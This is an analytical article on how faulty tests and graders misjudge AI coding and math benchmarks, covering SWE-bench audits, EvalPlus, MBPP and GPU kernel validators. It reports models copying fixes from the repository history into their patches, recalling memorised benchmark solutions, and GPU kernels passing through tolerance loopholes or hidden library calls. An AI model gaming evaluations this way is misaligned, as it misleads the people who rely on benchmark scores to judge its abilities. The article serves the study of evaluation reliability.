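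If the engineers were right, their review shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. They did not review the other 362. Tests that reject good patches must be rarer among those, since o3 passed them reliably. But tests that check too little could be more common, because they make a task easier to pass. If 5% of the 362 were faulty, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%.

Even the lower bound is well above an earlier estimate by Brand and Denain (2025), who put the share of faulty tasks between 5% and 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 to be invalid, and extrapolated to the rest. They applied strict criteria to get an upper bound. OpenAI's reviewers found proportionally more flaws in a larger sample of difficult tasks. Epoch AI, which published the 2025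 estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The best reported score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would already have solved about 97% of the other tasks, leaving little room for the score to rise. But some models did solve tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31.

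### How training exposure helps a model pass

In one such task, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter named edit_only in Django, a framework for building websites. The task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an edit_only parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. An equally good programmer who had never seen a later version of Django would probably have chosen another name and failed the tests.

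Contamination, where a model has seen benchmark tasks or their solutions in training, changes the grader's sensitivity. Suppose two models each write working fixes for 90% of the 500 tasks, and the tests accept working fixes on the 418 tasks without a known flaw. Both models pass 376 of those. Model A was not trained on the solutions and fails all 82 faulty tasks. Model B learned the hidden requirements of 31 of them in training and passes 28.

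| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working fixes | 450 | 450 |
| Credited on the 418 sound tasks | 376 | 376 |
| Credited on the 82 faulty tasks | 0 | 28 |
| Recorded accuracy | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity of the tests | 84% | 90% |

The two models are equally able, but the leaderboard shows a gap of 5.6 points because Model A loses credit for code that works just as well as Model B's. None of Model B's passes is a false positive.

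Exposure can also help a model more directly, by letting it reproduce a gold patch it remembers without solving the problem. The tests are right to accept the code, but the pass is weak evidence of what the model could do on a new problem. Better tests would remove Model B's advantage on hidden names, but they would still accept a memorized patch.

To check whether models had seen the tasks before, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced gold patches or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Given only the identifier of a task about username validation, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern and its line numbers. Another model checked the conversations in case GPT-5's questions had given away the answers. OpenAI published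 selected examples and no overall rate, so the results show that the models had seen some solutions, but not how much this raised their scores.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how hidden names affect failure rates on a different benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Of its 98 graded tasks, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that a solver could neither read nor infer. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. Because the units with hidden names might also have been harder, Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution, which otherwise passes. The tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

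The affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names. When Ding removed those tests, the ranking on that leaderboard stayed the same, and only the scores on individual projects changed.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and they are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. As in SWE-bench Verified, both the tasks and their tests come from project histories.

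Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter used each task's instructions, tests and model attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and explored the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the results as about 30%.

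| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details that the task doesn't specify | False negative |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that a solver can't reasonably infer | False negative |
| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False negative |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False positive |

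The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of the misleading cases, from the library catalogue OpenLibrary. The instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so code that followed the instructions failed.

The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. Engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). Such tests are harder to notice than strict ones because an incomplete patch that passes looks like any other success, while a working patch that fails leaves an error message to investigate. The filter may have missed some low-coverage tests for the same reason, and neither review included the 445 tasks it didn't flag.

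*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a later repair effort, reports repairing or retiring 480 tasks, 66% of the original set. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes tasks with faulty software environments or with descriptions that leak information about the tests, and some of these problems may never have changed a verdict.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI did not recommend a replacement and asked for new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers.

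### Passing 80.3% when 30% is broken

The best recorded score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models can pass some broken tasks, so scores can exceed 70% even if 30% of tasks are broken. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but in OpenAI's reviews, only 531 tasks were not flagged as broken by the agents, and only 482 by the engineers. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents flagged, and at least 105 that the engineers flagged.

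Low-coverage tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. Excluding the 30 tasks that the agents put in this category, 170 are broken in other ways, which gives a ceiling of 76.7%. By the engineers' count, 180 are broken in other ways, and the ceiling is 75.4%. Both ceilings are below 80.3%, so low-coverage tests can't account for at least 26 to 36 of the passes. The real number is probably higher, since this assumes that the model solved every sound task.

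Some broken tasks can still be passed. A solver may sometimes guess a hidden requirement, and OpenAI's categories don't imply that every attempt must fail. Reviewers may also have been too strict, although the use of five engineers and a separate agent review makes that unlikely to be the main explanation.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. In February, OpenAI found that contamination was rarer in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But a model may need to remember only a function name or the wording of an error message, not a whole patch. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the companies acknowledge this issue in their own announcements. OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic disclosed when it released Claude Opus 4.7 that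 its checks had flagged some problems.

Some models could also look up the solution instead of remembering it, because SWE-Bench Pro's test environments contained each project's full version history, including the fix. VentureBeat reported an audit by the startup Datacurve in which Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the fix and pasted it into their own patches in more than 12% of the attempts reviewed. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix. A copied fix contains all the hidden names, so it passes strict tests as easily as fair ones. Epoch AI prevents copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and blocking network access.

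These explanations leave different evidence. Copying shows up in the commands an agent ran, recalled names appear in the patch but not in the task, and weak tests pass patches that omit part of the request. With a list of the broken tasks, outsiders could count how often each model passed them and examine how it did so, but Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks.

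### Datacurve's error rates

OpenAI's audits counted faulty tasks, which doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong, because a strict test may reject nearly every working patch or only one in ten. In May 2026 Datacurve released its own benchmark, DeepSWE, along with a comparison of the two benchmarks' graders that checked individual verdicts. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for about 900 trials per benchmark. An LLM judge assessed whether each patch really solved the problem, and Datacurve compared these assessments with the test results.

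According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests passed wrong patches 8.5% of the time and failed correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Read literally, these are conditional rates, so 8.5% would be the share of incorrect patches that passed (1 − q0) and 24% the share of correct patches that failed (1 − q1).

The same article says that the tests gave the wrong verdict on 32% of all trials. That can't be true if the rates are conditional. The overall share of wrong verdicts would then be 0.24θ + 0.085(1 − θ), where θ is the share of patches that really work, and this weighted average can't exceed 24%. Unless the overall figure is a mistake, 8.5% and 24.0% must both be shares of all trials, which fits their sum of 32.5%.

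The distinction changes the size of the bias. If the numbers are shares of all trials, recorded accuracy was on average 24.0 − 8.5 = 15.5 percentage points too low, whatever the true accuracy θ was. If they are conditional rates, the bias (recorded minus true accuracy) is 0.085 − 0.325θ, which is zero when θ is about 26%, positive below that and increasingly negative above it.

| True accuracy (θ) | Wrong verdicts, if the rates are conditional | Bias, if the rates are conditional | False negative rate, if they are shares of all trials | False positive rate, if they are shares of all trials |
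|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.7% | −4.5 points | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 17.8% | −11.0 points | 40% | 21% |
| 80% | 20.9% | −17.5 points | 30% | 43% |

The last two columns show how much the press version understates the errors. If 60% of the patches worked, the tests rejected 40% of the working ones, not 24%, and accepted 21% of the faulty ones, not 8.5%. Youden's J would then be 0.39, not the 0.675 implied by the press version, and a true ten-point difference between two models would shrink to about four points in the measured scores if the tests had the same error rates for both.

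Grading errors could help explain why leading models scored so similarly on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reports that their scores spanned 30 points there and 70 on DeepSWE. But DeepSWE's tasks also take more code, with reference solutions that add 668 lines on average, against 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. Longer tasks could spread the scores out even if both benchmarks graded every solution correctly.

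For DeepSWE, it makes little difference how the error rates are interpreted. If they are shares of all trials, they add up to 1.4% and the bias is −0.8 points. If they are conditional rates, the bias is between +0.3 and −1.1 points.

### How reliable is Datacurve's comparison?

The 900 trials cover only 30 tasks, so they give a less precise estimate than 900 independent trials would. If a hidden test imports an unstated name, it will reject nearly all the working patches for that task, whichever model wrote them. Eight such tasks, with 30 trials each, could account for all of the roughly 216 rejections behind the 24% figure. The width of the 95% interval around 24% is somewhere between about three points either way, which assumes that all the trials are independent, and a range of about 9% to 39%, which assumes that every trial on a task has the same result.

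This comparison measures the tests against verdicts from the LLM judge, not from human reviewers. If the judge approved faulty patches, the tests' correct rejections of those patches would count as false negatives. For example, if the tests were perfect, half of the patches worked, and the judge approved a fifth of the rest, the comparison would wrongly count 10% of all patches as false negatives.

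A judge that careless should have disagreed with DeepSWE's tests too, but it almost never did. This suggests the judge is reliable, though the agreement may partly reflect how the tasks were made. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks, each with a hand-written verifier (a test program) that checks observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation. Patches for such tasks may be easier to judge. Datacurve wrote both the tasks and the verifiers, and it has a commercial interest in its benchmark looking better than the established one.

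OpenAI's engineers and agents independently found a similar pattern in SWE-Bench Pro, where strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts were more common than low-coverage tests. One of Datacurve's examples closely resembles the Pylint case. The gold patch had restructured a private helper function, while an agent wrote the same logic directly where it was needed. The agent's code worked, but the tests tried to import a name that existed only in the gold patch.

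In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the benchmark's 113 reference solutions through its own verifier. All of them failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a software component. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when rerun individually. Kim didn't determine whether the cause was a broken task, a test that gives different results from run to run, or a change in software the project depends on. A task whose own reference solution fails is likely to reject other good solutions as well.

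Four faulty tasks in 113 is compatible with Datacurve's 1.1%. A random sample of 30 tasks would contain about one of the four on average, and none of them 29% of the time. The false negative share for the whole benchmark could therefore be higher than in the sample.

Datacurve revised the benchmark in June. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), it removed unreliable tests, fixed dependencies that had changed, and started grading patches in a separate environment, where an agent can't tamper with the testing software. The order at the top stayed the same and most scores moved by a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. That is a large change for a benchmark whose grader was supposedly wrong in 1.4% of trials, although a change in how the agents are run may account for some of it.

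Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had by then decided that SWE-Bench Pro was too easy to game and replaced it with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

### Testing the tests

An auditor can show that a test is unfair by finding a correct patch that it rejects, rather than relying on anyone's opinion of the test itself. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two AI models examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks used to train coding agents, and flagged every check that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged check, coding agents then wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the task description but differs from the gold patch in the disputed detail, and ran the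 tests on it. For the Pylint task, a witness would be a working patch that gives the function a different name. The check counts as faulty only if the tests reject a witness.

Someone must still judge whether the witness follows the description, but that is a narrower question than whether a test is fair, and anyone can reproduce the result. Repair was harder than detection. The researchers mostly kept the tests unchanged and added the missing requirement to the description, trying not to reveal the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the researchers' checks.

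*SWE-Bench Pro V2* used more human work in its repairs. Its 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging flags raised by AI agents. They checked each repair by blind re-implementation, which means writing a new solution without having seen the original. If a competent programmer working only from the description can't pass the tests, the tests still require something the description leaves out. The cleaned benchmark has 642 tasks.

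Tightening weak tests can make them reject working code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that adds tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch faulty patches that the original tests accept. The method uses the gold patch to write these tests, so it can repeat the original developers' mistake of tying tests to details of that patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the method's creators inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that had this flaw, and revised or removed those tests.

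After that correction, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, or about 20%. This is a share of accepted patches, not a false positive rate, and some of the rejected patches may have been valid. In a sample of 100, reviewers classified 46 as logic errors and 29 as incomplete fixes, which typically repaired the reported case but missed related ones elsewhere in the code. The rest mixed up data types or failed on boundary cases such as empty inputs.

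## Tests that accept wrong programs: HumanEval and GPU kernels

Tests can also accept a program that doesn't work, as the low-coverage tests in SWE-Bench Pro did. A test runs a program on one input and checks the result. If the expected result is right, a failure proves the program wrong, but a pass shows only that the program is right on that input. Trying every input is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 585 years.

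### Three passes and a failure

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example written by ChatGPT. The function should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. In simplified form, it reads:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line sorts the shared elements correctly, but the third turns them back into a set, and Python sets don't preserve order.

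| First list | Second list | Required result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three tests come from the benchmark, and the function passes them by luck. Standard Python stores a small set in eight slots and chooses a whole number's slot by its remainder when divided by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first. Any test whose shared elements all lie between 0 and 7 would fail to expose the bug.

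Programmers often measure how thorough tests are by coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Coverage wouldn't have helped here, because the function has no branches, so a single test runs all of it.

More tests catch more wrong programs, but how much they help depends on how rare the failures are. If test inputs are random, a program that fails on 1% of inputs passes ten tests 90% of the time, but passes 764 tests only about once in 2,000 attempts. A program that fails on 0.01% of inputs still passes 764 tests 93% of the time. Testers therefore look for inputs likely to cause failures, such as empty lists and boundary values.

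### How EvalPlus extended HumanEval

ChatGPT wrote its function for a task in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks that was a standard measure of coding ability in 2023. Each task had 9.6 tests on average. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which raised the average to 764.

EvalPlus first prompted ChatGPT with a task's reference solution and some existing inputs to get difficult new ones. This produced about 30 inputs per task. A program then made about 1,000 more by changing these slightly, for instance by adding 1 to a number, repeating part of a string or removing an item from a list. EvalPlus ran the reference solution on every input to get the expected results.

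Some of the new inputs made no sense for the task, such as a negative length. A correct program may do anything with such an input, so a test that uses it can reject correct code. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts for 83 of the tasks. A contract is a condition, such as n > 0, that every input must meet, and EvalPlus discarded inputs that broke it.

Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. The largest falls, which the study gives as 19.3% to 28.9%, are relative to the original score and aren't percentage points. With one program per task, the published scores convert into counts:

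| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed the extended tests | Failed the extended tests | Of these failures, accepted by the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 27 | 25 | 139 | 2 (1%) |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 120 | 10 (8%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 60 | 16 (27%) |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 39 | 20 (51%) |

If the extended tests are right, the last column gives the original tests' false positive rate, which rises from 1% for the weakest of these models to 51% for GPT-4. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while a strong model's wrong programs handle ordinary cases and fail only on unusual ones. A test suite's specificity therefore depends on which model wrote the programs. The false positives widened GPT-4's lead over CodeGen-16B, which was 81 tasks on the extended tests and 91 on the original ones. With constant error rates,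 they would have narrowed it.

Two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT on the extended tests, but by only six and two of the 164 tasks. Those leads are too small to settle which model was better, though the study presents the result as a corrected ranking.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues kept the original tests and added only enough new ones to run the same branches as the full suite, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. When they instead chose tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, GPT-4 scored 78.7% with an average of 13.8 tests per task, close to its score with all 764.

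### Faulty reference solutions

Because EvalPlus gets its expected results from the reference solution, a bug in that solution makes the expected result wrong for every test that triggers it. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 reference solutions, compared them with the originals, and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

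One of the ten checks whether a date is valid. For the months with 30 days, it rejects the date if this condition holds:

month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the condition holds whenever the day is above 30, whatever the month. The reference solution therefore rejects 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's original tests included such a date. If EvalPlus had generated its tests from this solution, they would have rejected correct programs.

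### How many MBPP rejections were right

This did happen on MBPP, a set of 974 simple Python problems with three tests each. The EvalPlus project later extended the tests for 378 of them to about 105 per problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of programs that the extended tests reject, and that only about half of such programs were wrong.

Both figures come from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), but they describe different sets of programs. For the first, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, wrote 16 programs per problem, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. That percentage is a share of accepted programs, so it isn't the false positive rate.

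For the second figure, Zhang trained the same model further on 250 of the problems and rewarded it for passing the original tests. During training, the model wrote 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Zhang classified all of them under written rules approved by a person and confirmed 1,342 (47.6%) as wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the programs cluster on a few problems.

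Zhang estimates that 13.7% of the accepted programs in the first set were wrong, after excluding artefacts of the tests. Multiplying the two figures would give 7%, which is too low. The 47.6% depends on how thoroughly the extended tests are checked for faults. It started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang found more. If every problem counts equally, the average share of wrong programs is 81%, which means that a few badly tested problems produced many of the mistaken rejections.

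The appendix describes several of these problems:

- One asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its record of the longest run, so it gives 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. As a result, 48 of the 102 extended tests demand answers that a correct program wouldn't give.
- Another accepts only whole numbers, but three of its tests use decimals such as 1000000.0. All 97 programs rejected on this problem were casualties of the tests.
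- A third asks whether the brackets in an expression balance. One test uses an empty string, which the problem doesn't mention. For 60 of the 81 rejected programs, that was the only test they failed, but the other 21 really were wrong.

Some other programs gave correct results too slowly. Whether that makes them wrong depends on whether the task sets a time limit.

A longer test suite can also miss errors that a shorter one catches. Zhang used only the extended tests, and in training runs that rewarded passing them, 1.4% of the accepted programs failed the original three tests.

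Having a language model read the code could catch some of the remaining errors. Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge programs without running them. Given one correct program and one false positive from a small model, it would rate the correct one higher about 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. For programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, this fell to 62%. A second model did about as badly on the same programs, so the drop was probably due to subtler errors rather than a judge's bias towards its own work. Stronger models' mistakes were also harder to detect with HumanEval's tests.

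### Kernels and validators

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Its output must be correct, but AI companies also want it to be fast, because their models spend most of their running time in kernels. Language models now write many candidate kernels. A grader called a validator accepts or rejects each one, typically by running it and a reference program on a few random inputs and comparing the outputs.

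The outputs rarely match exactly, because computers round decimal numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. The validator therefore needs a tolerance, which can itself cause false positives. The benchmark KernelBench accepts an output y when its distance from the reference r satisfies

|y − r| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |r|

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a task where the largest correct value is about 0.000004. The test's tolerance is too large for numbers this small, so a kernel that returns only zeros without computing anything passes. Two kernels in the study exploited a loophole of this kind. The mathematics checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 had a related problem, since its tolerance grew too large for big numbers.

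The inputs can also be too uniform. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, points out that the usual checks keep each input's shape (its dimensions) the same and vary only the values. Sarkar tested 24 kernels, nine of them with planted bugs, on varied inputs and compared the results with a more precise calculation. This test caught all nine buggy kernels and accepted the other 15. The set is too small and artificial to show how common such bugs are in practice.

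### How KernelAudit decided which kernels fail

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of six validators. To get trusted verdicts for comparison, the researchers built an audit that checks whether a kernel meets three obligations.

The first is a correct output. The audit runs up to 16 kinds of test, which can include repeated calls and changes to the values, shapes and memory layout. It sets each test's tolerance by running the reference program at two levels of precision and measuring how much the results differ.

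The second is that the kernel does the work itself. Nvidia and others supply libraries of fast routines, and a candidate can produce correct outputs by calling one of them. The audit records such calls, then reruns the candidate with random noise in place of the routine's result. If the final output changes, the candidate depended on the routine. Another check compares the programs launched on the GPU with a list of 23,666 known library routines.

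The third obligation is honest timing, because a new kernel is meant to be fast. The audit checks, for example, whether candidates tamper with the clock. It found none that did, but it also missed a planted kernel that hid some of its work from the timer.

A kernel fails if it clearly violates any obligation and passes if it meets all three. Otherwise, the audit gives no verdict. The two main collections, CUDA-L1 and AI-CUDA-Engineer, contain 470 AI-written kernels, of which 268 failed, 96 passed and 106 got no verdict.

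### Two rates with the same numerator

The validators accepted between 120 and 233 of the 268 failing kernels and rejected between 0 and 12 of the 96 good ones.

| Validator | Failing kernels accepted (of 268) | Good kernels accepted (of 96) | Miss rate | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 120 | 94 | 44.8% | 56.1% |
| MusaCoder | 137 | 94 | 51.1% | 59.3% |
| DeepReinforce | 173 | 94 | 64.6% | 64.8% |
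| robust-kbench | 193 | 84 | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| KernelBench | 203 | 88 | 75.7% | 69.8% |
| KernelGYM | 233 | 96 | 86.9% | 70.8% |

Both rates in the table have the same numerator, the number of failing kernels accepted, which is 233 for KernelGYM. The miss rate, which is the false positive rate 1 − q0, divides this by all 268 failing kernels to give 86.9%. The false-accept rate divides it by all 329 kernels that KernelGYM accepted to give 70.8%. This is 1 − precision, so it also depends on how many good kernels there were to accept.

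KernelGYM's false-accept rate of 70.8% is only slightly better than the 73.6% (268/364) that a validator would get by accepting every kernel. DeepReinforce's two rates are nearly equal only because it accepted 267 kernels in total, close to the number of incorrect kernels, 268.

The 106 kernels without a verdict add some uncertainty. KernelGYM's false-accept rate would fall to 60% if all those it accepted were counted as good, and rise to 75% if they were all counted as failing. Li and colleagues also reconstructed DeepReinforce and MusaCoder from publications and ran KernelGYM without one of its own safeguards, so the figures describe those versions.

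### Which defects slip through

Most of the failing kernels, 229 of 268, relied on library routines for their main computation. Comparing outputs can't detect this at any tolerance, because the library's outputs are correct. In one case, the candidate's code failed to compile, and a wrapper silently ran the standard library version instead. Three of the six validators accepted this candidate.

Only CUDA-Agent and MusaCoder check for library calls, and their checks worked on one collection but not the other. CUDA-Agent accepted 23 of the 148 failing kernels from CUDA-L1, compared with KernelGYM's 136. On AI-CUDA-Engineer, CUDA-Agent and KernelGYM each accepted 97 of 120. CUDA-Agent blocks only one way of calling the library, so kernels that call it another way can still pass.

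Other defects appear only under conditions that a validator doesn't try. One kernel from a smaller collection gave the right output on its first call and wrong outputs on its second and third. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that the choice of what to test therefore matters more than the exact tolerance. For example, a kernel that gives a different answer on each run is wrong under any tolerance.

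### Wrong under which contract?

Whether a library call is a defect depends on the task's contract, which covers permitted methods as well as valid inputs. Li and colleagues compare two tasks. One asks for a custom kernel that adds numbers, so calling the library's addition routine defeats the purpose, and a validator that always allows the routine accepts bad kernels. The other asks for a custom matrix multiplication but explicitly allows the library's addition routine for a small final step, so a validator that always forbids the routine rejects good kernels.

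The main figures depend on a contract that Li and colleagues chose, which required every kernel in the two main collections to do its core work without the library. The original prompts asked for faster code and contained no general ban on library calls, so many of the 268 "failing" kernels may have done what their prompts allowed.

The audit found wrong outputs for only 60 kernels in the two collections. KernelGYM accepted about 30 of them, so if only outputs count, 9.1% of the kernels it accepted were wrong, compared with 70.8% under the stricter contract. Tolerance also matters more when only outputs count. KernelBench and robust-kbench, which have much tighter tolerances than KernelGYM, accepted about 12 and 11 of the 60, respectively.

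A handwritten kernel called llama_ffw passed every output test, and all six validators accepted it, but library routines accounted for 99.6% of its GPU running time. The audit failed it, but two human reviewers called it acceptable because its description disclosed that the matrix multiplications were unchanged.

The reviewers examined 120 kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts, under a rule that allowed library calls if the code declared them. When the results are weighted to represent all 716 kernels in the study, the audit failed about 96% of the kernels that the reviewers called defective and about 37% of those they called clean. Of the kernels that each validator accepted from the main collections, between 44% and 52% were defective by the reviewers' standard, compared with 56% to 71% by the audit's. Before a third person settled their disputes, the reviewers agreed on correctness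 for 91% of the kernels and on library use for 80%.

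## Correct final answers reached by invalid reasoning

A mathematics solution can end in the right number without a valid argument. Marking it correct is a false positive only if the score is meant to measure sound reasoning and not just the answer. Similarly, a GPU kernel can produce the right output and still fail if the task required it to do the computation itself.

### A point that returns to its starting place

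*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem in which a process P reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. Six applications of P take a point S₀ to S₆ = (−7, −1), and the problem is to find S₀.

P sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and applying it again gives back (x, y). Any even number of applications therefore changes nothing, and S₀ is also (−7, −1).

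A small language model gave this answer, but its method was wrong. To get from S₆ to S₅, it should have undone all three moves of P. Instead, it undid one move and called the result S₅, undid the next and called the result S₄, and so on. After six moves it had undone P only twice, so the point it called S₀ was really S₄. The answer was still right because S₀ and S₄ are the same point. If the question had given S₄ = (−7, −1) instead of S₆, the right answer would have been the same, but this method would have produced (−7, 3).

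A second model correctly derived the answer from the fact that P undoes itself. It then computed the points one by one as a check, but wrote (7, 1) for S₃ instead of (7, 3). Mang and colleagues also class this solution as a false positive.

| Target | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | True positive | True positive |
| Derivation that establishes the answer | False positive | True positive |
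| No error anywhere in the text | False positive | False positive |

The experts in this study sorted false positives into six types. The most common, with 34 of 131 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the right expression appears after steps that don't lead to it. Numerical coincidences accounted for 22. In one of these, a solution gave a probability of 9/20 when the true value was 7/22, but the question asked for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way.

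### How much credit the stricter target removes

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which the researchers had trained further by rewarding correct final answers. It wrote four solutions to each of 170 competition-style problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. Four PhD students with advanced mathematical training marked the reasoning. They could use search engines and language models, and they could discard solutions beyond their expertise.

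Mang and colleagues report that 152 (38%) of 403 solutions with the right answer had unsound reasoning. If the 403 are all the right answers among the 680 solutions, requiring sound reasoning as well lowers the model's accuracy from about 59% to 37%. An answer matcher that never misjudges an answer would then have a false positive rate of 35%, because it accepts 152 of the 429 solutions with a wrong answer or unsound reasoning.

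The experts also graded solutions from a version of the model trained with rewards for its reasoning. Across both versions, 304 of the 859 solutions with correct answers used invalid reasoning. The share was 14% on MATH-500, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench, so no single correction factor would convert answer accuracy into reasoning accuracy.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same 859 solutions.

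| Expert verdict | Judge: sound | Judge: unsound | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (555) | 462 | 93 | 17% false negatives |
| Unsound (304) | 9 | 295 | 3% false positives |

The judge agreed with the experts on 88% of the solutions. The paper concludes that the judge "makes very few spurious accusations", but the experts had accepted 93 of the 388 solutions (24%) that it called unsound. The paper's precision figure of 98.1% is the share of solutions passed by the judge that the experts also accepted.

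The study also used this judge to measure the share of AIME problems that the answer-trained model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The share was about 58% when only the final answer had to be right and 26.7% when the judge also had to approve the reasoning. The judge's errors could distort the second figure in either direction. Rejecting sound reasoning lowers it, but wrongly approving a single attempt is enough to count a problem as solved. If the judge had an independent 3% chance of approving each of 100 unsound solutions with the right answer, it would approve at least one 95% of the time.

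Larger models made such errors too. On 32 problems where all of the small model's correct answers had come from bad reasoning, experts found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of the 25 from OpenAI's o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than on an ordinary benchmark, because the researchers chose problems that invite shortcuts. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made it hard to tell bad reasoning from unwritten reasoning.

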